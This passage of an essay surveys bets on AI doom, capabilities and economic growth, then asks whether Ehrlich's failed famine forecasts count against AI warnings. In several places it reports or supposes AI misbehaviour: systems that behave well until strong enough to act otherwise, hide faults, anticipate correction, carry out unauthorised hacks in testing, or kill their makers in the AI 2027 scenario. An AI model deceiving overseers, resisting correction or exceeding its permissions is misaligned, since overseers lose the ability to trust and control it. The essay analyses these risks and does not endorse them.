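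*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan 2026) describes a bet with Colbourn on the 2017 terms but with a shorter wait. Caplan paid him $250 and is due $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives until 1 January 2030. Because the money doubles in under four years instead of thirteen, the break-even probability of doom rises from 35 percent to about 46 percent. Caplan argues that pessimists should still find the bet more attractive than in 2017, since AI has advanced faster than most people expected. He adds that he has never met anyone who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy their final years, as people who took their own pessimism seriously "obviously would".

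This argument has some force against people who are nearly certain of imminent doom. Suppose a woman who earns $60,000 a year borrows $50,000 at 8 percent above inflation and spends it evenly over four years. If the world survives, she repays $68,000 over the next four. In dollars alone, she expects to gain if she puts the chance of doom in the first four years above about 26 percent. But an extra dollar is worth less to people who already have more, so living on $43,000 a year during repayment would hurt her more than living on $72,500 a year beforehand would help. If her satisfaction rises with the logarithm of her spending, a standard assumption in economics, the break-even chance is about 43 percent.

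Someone who expects doom with 20 percent probability by 2050 shouldn't borrow at all on those terms. Banks also don't lend large sums to people who plan to have nothing left when the loan falls due. And many pessimists want to prevent the catastrophe rather than enjoy the time before it, so they need a good reputation and some savings if they succeed. The absence of huge debts is decent evidence against anyone who claims to be 90 percent sure of doom within four years, but weak evidence against people who give lower probabilities or later dates. Colbourn comes fairly close to doing what Caplan recommends, except that he spent the borrowed money on campaigning.

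### Bets on what AI can do

Betting on AI capabilities avoids the problem of collecting, because both sides expect to be alive when a system passes a test. In April 2022 a post on LessWrong claimed a better than 30 percent chance that AI would reach extremely dangerous levels of capability within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu responded in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* by naming seven milestones and offering to bet up to $1,000 that AI would reach no more than one of them. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a human can.) They offered even odds for the period to the start of 2026, but for the period to 2030 a taker would have to risk $3 to win $1.

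Four of the milestones were high scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming, including a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The others were a training run on about $1 billion of hardware, a robot that could wash dishes and put them away, and a Tesla that made less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles. Two people took the bet. Matthew Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Tamay Besiroglu that December, both more than two years before the earlier deadline.

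The offer was a poor test of the claim that had provoked it. Anyone taking the bet needed to be more than 75 percent sure that two milestones would be met by 2030, whereas the post put the chance of something more extreme at only about 30 percent. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who thought AGI was close should expect several of them. This argument is persuasive for the mathematics and programming tests but less so for the dishwashing test, since a dangerous system might not need a robot body.

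Barnett later wrote that the bet had been a bad one even for someone who expected slow progress. On the general knowledge test, for example, the milestone was only 80 percent on each subject, even though random guessing scores 25 percent and the trend already pointed to more than 90 percent within a few years. The early concessions therefore reflect carelessly chosen milestones as well as fast progress. Barnett also thought there was a huge gap between doing well on benchmarks and transforming the economy, and losing the bet doesn't refute that.

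He soon took the other side of a bet on AI progress. ChatGPT had got a D on Caplan's labour economics midterm, and Caplan (2023), in *AI Bet!*, reasoned that at least 95 percent of new technologies fall far short of their promise. By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses, and Barnett wins $500 if it gets an A on at least five. Barnett paid his $500 stake in advance. Caplan grades the exams, but Barnett can appeal to the economist Alex Tabarrok, who can replace a flawed exam with an older one.

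Three months later GPT-4 took the same midterm and scored 73 out of 100, an A and the equivalent of the fourth-best result in the class. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan says he would have expected a C that year and a B in three years, and admits that "base rates have clearly failed me". He suspected that his blog post with the answers had got into the training data, but *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reports that the model then got the top score on an exam for a course he had never taught. He gave himself a 10 to 15 percent chance of winning by luck and did not concede. Neither man appears to have announced a settlement by December 2026. The exams measure how well a model can explain undergraduate economics, which has no obvious connection to whether it would obey its owners.

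Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, chose harder tasks. Their agreement, published on 30 December 2024, lists ten. Ordinary adults can do some of them, such as following the plot of a new film, while others, such as writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code, would challenge experts. If AI can do eight of the ten by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. To expect a gain, Brundage therefore needed to be at least 91 percent confident of winning, while Marcus needed only a 9 percent chance. The agreement includes a request that readers not infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

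Three of the tasks are to produce Pulitzer-caliber books, Oscar-caliber screenplays and Nobel-caliber discoveries. Since AI can fail only two of the ten tasks, Brundage can't win without at least one of these, and a panel of judges will have to decide what qualifies. The panel may take months after the deadline, so the bet is still open. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, Marcus expected no single system to manage more than four tasks by the end of 2025. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him an 83 percent chance of winning, but that forecast is almost two years old and is weak evidence of his chances now.

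Both men think eight successes would be strong evidence of general intelligence, which makes their bet a better proxy for dangerous capability than an economics exam. But they don't disagree much about the danger. Brundage wants brakes on AI development, and Marcus worries about rapid progress that outpaces alignment, so either could win the bet without changing his mind about the risk.

Yudkowsky's bet with Paul Christiano, another prominent alignment researcher, has been settled in Yudkowsky's favor. The two argued in 2021 about how suddenly AI would advance, and had trouble finding a disagreement they could test "before the end of days". *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) sets out the terms. Christiano gave AI at most an 8 percent chance of winning Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 percent. They staked one bit of "epistemic credit" instead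 of money. A bit is a factor of two, and gold was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's forecast as on Christiano's, so an observer who had trusted both equally could give Yudkowsky twice as much weight after AI won it. If AI had failed, the ratio would have been 92 to 84 in Christiano's favor, and the observer could have given him only about a tenth more weight than Yudkowsky.

In July 2025 a version of Google's Gemini solved five of the six problems within the time limit, scoring 35 points out of 42. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that Olympiad coordinators graded the answers. OpenAI announced that its own graders had given its model the same score. On the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano had stated what he would accept, including the 4.5-hour limit for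 each day's problems. He confirmed that Yudkowsky had won.

Christiano had also given only a 4 percent chance that AI would solve the hardest problem, and neither system did. For this reason *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, says the result was not clear-cut. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was far beyond anything a system had managed. An easier or harder set of problems could have changed the winner even if AI's abilities had been the same. Yudkowsky's forecast was better than Christiano's, but 16 percent still meant that he thought gold was unlikely.

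Christiano linked this bet to the larger argument in advance. He wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 percent, and his probability of a very abrupt takeoff from 30 to 50 percent, with smaller changes if the hardest problem went unsolved. Few other bettors have said beforehand how much a loss would change their minds. But these forecasts are about when powerful AI will arrive and how suddenly, and predicting doom from them requires a further argument.

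### Bets on the economy

Bets on output come closer to measuring AI's effect on the world. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes Caplan's bet with the co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in any year through 2044, real world output is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise he pays $1,000. Karnofsky breaks even if his chance of winning is about 17 percent. Quadrupling output in 20 years takes growth of 7.2 percent a year, which is well short of explosive growth but more than double the recent pace.

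Karnofsky included both directions because he expects AI to change the economy dramatically but isn't sure whether for better or worse. Caplan must count production that official statistics miss, such as things misaligned AI systems build in space for their own purposes. Karnofsky could therefore win because of a boom that made everyone rich or one that humans had no part in. He wouldn't be paid if humanity went extinct, since the stakes are void if either man dies.

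Settling disputes depends heavily on trust. Karnofsky wins if Caplan finds it "plausible" that output passed one of the thresholds. This low standard favours Karnofsky, but Caplan is judging a bet he has a stake in. If Caplan dies, one of three people he has named will declare a winner, but no one will pay.

The largest of these bets has more precise terms. In August 2026 the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. MacAskill's side wins if, by the end of 2033, US real output per person has grown by at least 15 percent within a single year. The four-to-one odds imply a 20 percent chance of this, but MacAskill and his partners may need to believe the chance is somewhat higher, because an extra dollar is worth less in a suddenly rich world. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven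 Growth* (2026) calls the disagreement genuine and sides with Moll.

The terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) compare output per person in each quarter with the highest level reached up to a year earlier. Without this clause, the recovery from a recession could let the wrong side win. If output per person fell from 100 to 85 and recovered to 100 within a year, the recovery would count as growth of almost 18 percent, even though output was no higher than its previous peak.

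Another clause counts only humans in the population, though output from AI still counts in full. Without this clause, MacAskill's side could lose because AI had spread so widely. If official statistics began to count digital minds as residents, and there were ten for every American, output per person would fall by more than 90 percent even if total output had not changed.

If the first estimate puts growth between 14.5 and 15.5 percent, the two sides wait for the government's third estimate, and later revisions can't reopen the bet. A neutral arbiter, not yet chosen, will settle other disputes, for example if the government abandons the data series. There is no escrow, so payment depends on the bettors' reputations. If MacAskill wins, his $40,000 goes to a charity that works on AI safety or other existential risks.

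A win for either side would not settle the question of doom. Output could grow by 15 percent in a year while people remained in control of AI, or it could grow slowly until a system that had never left the laboratory seized power. Yudkowsky expects something closer to the second case. In his exchange with Christiano, he said that a doubling of the world economy within four years was more likely in Christiano's picture of the future than in his own. Christiano was willing to bet on it, and suggested that Yudkowsky should win once the end of the world looked too close for four more years of progress. He admitted that a bet that paid out only right before the end was unsatisfying.

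## Do failed forecasts of doom count against warnings about AI?

Bets can't settle whether AI will cause extinction, so many people judge AI doom forecasts by how earlier warnings turned out. They often cite Ehrlich's.

### The sceptics' case

More than fifty years ago, Ehrlich said, "Sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come." Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) quotes the line because it could easily pass for one of Yudkowsky's. The article argues that both men impressed academics, spread panic and never named a date by which they would admit they were wrong. At 90, Ehrlich still thought his only mistake had been the timing, and the article predicts that Yudkowsky will likewise keep forecasting doom for decades.

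Issues & Insights' *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026) made a similar comparison after Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry in September with a public warning. It compared his warning with Greta Thunberg's 2018 warning about fossil fuels and Ehrlich's 1970 forecast that 100 to 200 million people a year would starve over the next decade.

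Ehrlich's failed forecasts don't show that Yudkowsky is wrong, but past false alarms can help us judge how much an expert's alarm is worth as evidence. Suppose experts raise the alarm about nine in ten real dangers, but also about six in ten imaginary ones. An alarm then multiplies the odds that the danger is real by only 1.5. Ben Landau-Taylor's April 2026 Palladium essay, *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, gives reasons to think false alarms are common. He writes that since the First World War, people have feared that bombing, fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution or global warming would end civilisation. Each time, he says, intellectuals described a disaster that was possible in principle, and then they or their popularisers slid into claiming that it was coming soon.

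Forecasters also lose little by being wrong. *Galton, Ehrlich, Buck*, a post on Astral Codex Ten by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, lists Ehrlich's many honours, including a MacArthur fellowship and the Crafoord Prize, both of which Ehrlich won in 1990, the year he paid Simon. Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, complains that the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences published a tribute in November that called him a visionary and included one paragraph on *The Population Bomb*. If false alarms do experts no harm, we should expect many of them.

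### How confident are the AI forecasts?

The warnings that sceptics quote are often less certain than Ehrlich's. The editorial opens by shortening Coxon's warning to "AI can kill us all by the end of the decade", but according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could". Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at Anthropic, agreed and put the risk at more than 10 percent over the next decade. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) reports that Alexander's estimates of the chance that AI wipes out humanity have ranged from one in five to one in three. Hubinger and Alexander both think doom is a serious risk, but neither forecasts that it will probably happen.

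The more confident a forecast of disaster is, the more its failure counts against the forecaster. If one person gives a disaster a 95 percent chance and another gives it none, its absence favours the second by 20 to 1. If the first person had said one in three, it would favour the second by only 1.5 to 1. Ehrlich wrote as though mass famine was certain, so its absence counts heavily against him. If humanity survives the next decade, Hubinger's forecast will look only slightly worse than that of someone who saw no danger at all.

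Yudkowsky comes much closer to Ehrlich's confidence. He wrote in Time in 2023 that the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI is that everyone on Earth dies. But humanity's survival can't count against this forecast until someone builds such a system, and unless he specifies which systems would qualify, he can always say that nobody has built one yet.

Pessimists Archive is right that missing dates are a problem. Palladium reports that Yudkowsky deliberately avoids them, but he once gave children conceived in 2022 only "a fair chance" of "living to see kindergarten", which they should reach in about 2028. Alexander and his co-authors did give dates in *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025. In its bad ending, AI kills almost everyone in mid-2030. Pinker presents 2027 as the nearest thing they offer to a date for doom, but it was their most likely year for the arrival of AGI,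 and their median estimates for AGI ranged from 2028 to 2032.

### Who chose the cases?

Alexander argued on Astral Codex Ten in 2024 that a list of failed warnings means little unless someone has also counted the warnings that came true. He was replying to a Twitter thread that compared fears about AI with old fears about coffee. He pointed out that people worried too little about tobacco, leaded petrol and OxyContin, all of which did great harm. Anyone who treats AI as one more false alarm therefore has to show that false alarms are more common than neglected dangers, and he thought nobody had shown this.

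Alexander compares the coffee argument to saying that Russia will win a war because it has good tanks. If the speaker went looking for Russian advantages, finding one is no surprise. He admits that people on his own side argue this way too. They often cite Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to get one.

Sceptics can also be too quick to call a warning a failure. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, counts as a failure a 2019 warning that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions. Its reason is that Covid-19 killed 7 million people in three years, but that figure covers only reported deaths. The World Health Organization estimated almost 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, so the warning was roughly right.

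*The Doomers Were Right* (2025), by the blogger algon33, argues that even the warnings people laugh at were partly correct. Coffee houses did produce revolutionaries and looms did put weavers out of work, although the benefits were larger. This fairly corrects the sceptics' history, but warnings about lost jobs and changing habits have little in common with a forecast that most people will die.

The base rate depends heavily on the reference class. Landau-Taylor describes about eight popular fears before AI, counting nuclear blast and fallout separately, and none of them ended civilisation. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from a few cases, gives

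(s + 1) / (n + 2)

after s successes in n trials. Zero in eight gives 10 percent, which is close to Hubinger's figure. If we add 200 failed religious prophecies, the estimate falls to about 0.5 percent. If we instead count warnings of disasters that would kill millions, some came true, so the rate must be higher, but nobody seems to have made a careful count.

The rule assumes that the cases are alike and that we know nothing else about the new one. Several of the eight dangers, including nuclear war, haven't gone away. So the sceptics' list doesn't show that the risk from AI is tiny, and we can't use it to estimate that risk. People who fear AI often prefer to compare it with encounters between a more capable group and a less capable one, such as European colonists and the Aboriginal Tasmanians. Those encounters often went terribly for the weaker side, but they differ from the case of AI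 because the weaker side hadn't designed the stronger one.

Levy, in *Dreaming of the End of the World*, would narrow the set of relevant precedents by asking whether experts believed a warning and acted on it. He says few experts accepted Ehrlich's predictions, whereas climate scientists behave like people who believe theirs. He thinks it is probably too soon to judge the AI experts. The contrast with Ehrlich is less sharp than Levy suggests, because Borlaug and many others shared his underlying worry about population.

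AI researchers show some signs of sincerity. Coxon quit while Anthropic was preparing to go public, and in July 2026 more than 1,000 tech employees, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown. Sincere people can still be wrong. Ball (2026) argues in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that working in the industry makes people less reliable and that most of their predictions have failed. But in the settled bets on AI capabilities, most of the losers had expected slower progress.

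### What extinction would hide

If a forecast of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it. The resulting bias in the historical record is called an observer selection effect. Suppose 1,000 planets each face eight dangers in turn, each preceded by a warning and each with a 10 percent chance of causing extinction. About 430 planets would survive, and their historians would find that all eight warnings had failed. If the chance were 0.1 percent, about 992 planets would survive, and their historians would find the same record.

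Philosophers disagree about what the historians should conclude. Some think the record is not evidence either way, because any historian must find a record of survival. Others think survival is ordinary evidence of safety, because a planet was 2.3 times as likely to survive if the risk was low. Even on the second view, eight survivals out of eight are fairly weak evidence.

This selection effect doesn't excuse Ehrlich's forecast. A famine that killed half a billion people would have left more than three billion witnesses, so its absence is evidence that he was wrong. Nor can the effect explain why we haven't seen smaller AI disasters, or an AI takeover that leaves people alive. If advanced AI were very dangerous, we might expect accidents that kill thousands before one that kills everyone, unless the first serious failure leaves no survivors.

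### Would the forces that beat Ehrlich work on AI?

The NESS, a sceptics' blog, reasonably argues that Ehrlich's past errors justified doubt about his later claims, because he might still have been relying on the same false premises. Malthus and Ehrlich both assumed that the food supply couldn't grow fast enough. AI doom forecasters similarly assume that safety research can't advance fast enough, which raises the question of whether what rescued the food supply would work for safety research too.

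Prices would help less with AI safety than with copper, because a company that makes its AI safer pays the whole cost while everyone shares the benefit, as with a stable climate. Companies have a reason to fix faults that customers notice, such as an agent that deletes their files. They have less reason to look for hidden faults, and the pessimists mainly fear a system that behaves well until it is strong enough to act otherwise. In *AI 2027*, the AI kills its makers after it has cured most diseases and ended poverty, while they think they have solved alignment.

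Substitution would mean switching to safer kinds of AI, which may be possible where a narrow tool can do the job. But competition makes switching harder than it was for farmers, who could plant dwarf wheat without worrying about what other farmers would do. In February 2026 Anthropic removed a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks, arguing that less cautious rivals would otherwise dominate the industry.

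The biggest difference between famine and an AI takeover may be the time available to recover. After a bad harvest, India could import grain and plant again the next year, but an AI takeover might be quick and allow no second attempt. A capable AI might also anticipate attempts to correct it, whereas crop diseases evolve but don't make plans.

On the other hand, AI companies are getting some practice at correcting failures. AI tools carried out unauthorised hacks during testing in the summer of 2026, and in August OpenAI stopped training its latest models for two weeks, then resumed under tighter controls. People can probably correct AI systems much as they corrected farming if the systems keep failing in small, visible ways before they can fail in large ones, but the early fixes may be falsely reassuring if more capable systems get better at hiding their faults. I would give more weight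 to evidence about whether faults stay visible than to any count of past forecasts.

### Did the warnings prevent the famine?

A self-negating prophecy is a warning that fails to come true because people acted on it. Some of the sceptics' examples may fit this description. Landau-Taylor lists pollution among the feared problems that industry was able to deal with, but he notes that most wealthy countries made the clean-up compulsory.

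In *The Population Bomb Revisited* (2009), Paul and Anne Ehrlich credit *The Population Bomb* with drawing attention to population and argue that its basic message had become even more important. They concede that its scenarios were far off, especially in their timing, but think its worst flaw was that it was too optimistic. A defender could go further and argue that the attention prevented the famine it predicted.

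Showing that a warning prevented a disaster takes more evidence than the disaster's absence. People must have acted because of the warning, and there must be independent reason to think the disaster would otherwise have happened. The ozone layer is a good example. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons would destroy ozone, British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, and in 1987 governments agreed to cut production. The amount of ozone-destroying chlorine in the atmosphere later fell.

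The Y2K computer bug is a less clear case. The fault was real, since engineers could set a computer's clock forward to 2000 and see what broke. But countries that spent little on repairs also had few problems, perhaps because they had fewer computers or used software that others had already fixed.

Ehrlich's forecast fails this test. The Green Revolution was under way before his book came out, and he had written that no crash programme could prevent the famines. He can more plausibly claim to have won support for family planning. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Birth dearth' worries pale in comparison to overpopulation* reports that births per mother fell from 6 in 1972 to about 2.9, which Ehrlich attributed partly to education, contraception and jobs for women. But preventing a birth in 1972 saved only the food a small child would have eaten in the 1970s. India also avoided the predicted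 famine even though its population grew almost as much as the pessimists had expected.

The same defence could be used for any failed AI forecast. If nothing terrible has happened by 2036, forecasters can credit safety research or regulation, and they may be right. To make that claim testable, they need to predict what would happen without the precaution, then test that prediction on a small scale. For example, researchers who think a training method prevents deception can train one model with it and one without. They can't test extinction this way, but a theory that correctly predicts the smaller results deserves more trust.

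### Coercion in the name of a forecast

False alarms can do serious harm. After the Indian prime minister, Indira Gandhi, declared a state of emergency in June 1975, her son Sanjay gave the states sterilisation quotas. Officials withheld salaries and licences from people without a sterilisation certificate, and police picked up poor men at railway stations and bus stops. Demsas puts the number of sterilisations in 1976–77 at more than 8 million, and Alexander thinks well under half were plausibly voluntary. An official inquiry later recorded 1,774 deaths linked to the operations.

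China's one-child policy lasted from about 1980 to 2015, with exceptions for many rural families and ethnic minorities. In 1983, its harshest year, doctors performed about 21 million sterilisations and 14 million abortions, many of them forced. Fertility had already fallen from almost six births per woman in 1970 to fewer than three by the end of the decade, so the policy probably prevented far fewer births than the government claimed.

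Pessimists Archive overstates Ehrlich's influence by blaming both campaigns on his ideas, but he did endorse coercion. *The Population Bomb* argued that the United States should have encouraged India to sterilise all men with three or more children, and sent helicopters, surgical instruments and doctors. According to Astral Codex Ten, the World Bank later made its support for India conditional on more sterilisations.

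But India had started a national family planning programme in 1952, and the geographer Pierre Desrochers describes *The Population Bomb* as only the latest in a long line of similar works. The Breakthrough Institute's *The Cruelty Is the Point* calls Ehrlich's impact significant but places him in a long tradition. In *Just One Child* (2008), the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh traces China's policy largely to Song Jian, a missile scientist who drew on European population models. Ehrlich helped make coercion respectable in the West, but the Indian and Chinese governments had other sources for the idea.

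Critics see a similar danger in drastic AI policy. Pessimists Archive finds "grim echoes" in Yudkowsky's proposals to track every GPU sold (GPUs are the type of chip used to train AI) and to destroy rogue data centres by airstrike. It objects even to a six-month pause, because people could die waiting for drugs that AI would discover. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks how much individual liberty people should give up for such uncertain forecasts. The question has become more pressing since September 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to suspend AI development until a federal regulator exists.

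A bad remedy doesn't refute a forecast. Ehrlich's famine forecast was wrong regardless of India's forced sterilisations, which would have been inhumane even if he had been right. *Galton, Ehrlich, Buck* is mostly a dialogue, and one character argues that Ehrlich did the best he could given what he believed. Alexander rejects that view but admits he struggles to find a middle ground between it and extreme libertarianism. He agrees with another character that past atrocities should make people wary of similar actions but should rarely restrict what anyone may say or believe, since a society that bans beliefs can't correct its mistakes.

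India's experience is therefore a reason to demand more certainty before adopting violent or hard-to-reverse measures. A pause in training would fall mainly on a few companies, and a government could lift it. Bombing a data centre could start a war, so its advocates need a much stronger case.

### Wizards and prophets

Charles Mann's *The Wizard and the Prophet* (2018) contrasts Borlaug, the wizard who used science to get around natural limits, with the ecologist William Vogt, the prophet who wanted people to live within them. In the AI debate, the companies would be the wizards and Yudkowsky a prophet, and readers who know how the food story ended may expect the wizards to win again. But a commenter on the economics blog Noahpinion concluded from Mann's account that Borlaug's wheat was never a sure thing and that the world was lucky to get it in time. The comparison also fits AI badly. Vogt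 wanted people to consume less, whereas many people who fear AI like technology and want a technical solution. Yudkowsky, according to Palladium, thinks a properly aligned superintelligence would create a permanent utopia. The AI companies are also building what Yudkowsky warns about, whereas Borlaug's wheat was a remedy for the disaster the prophets feared.
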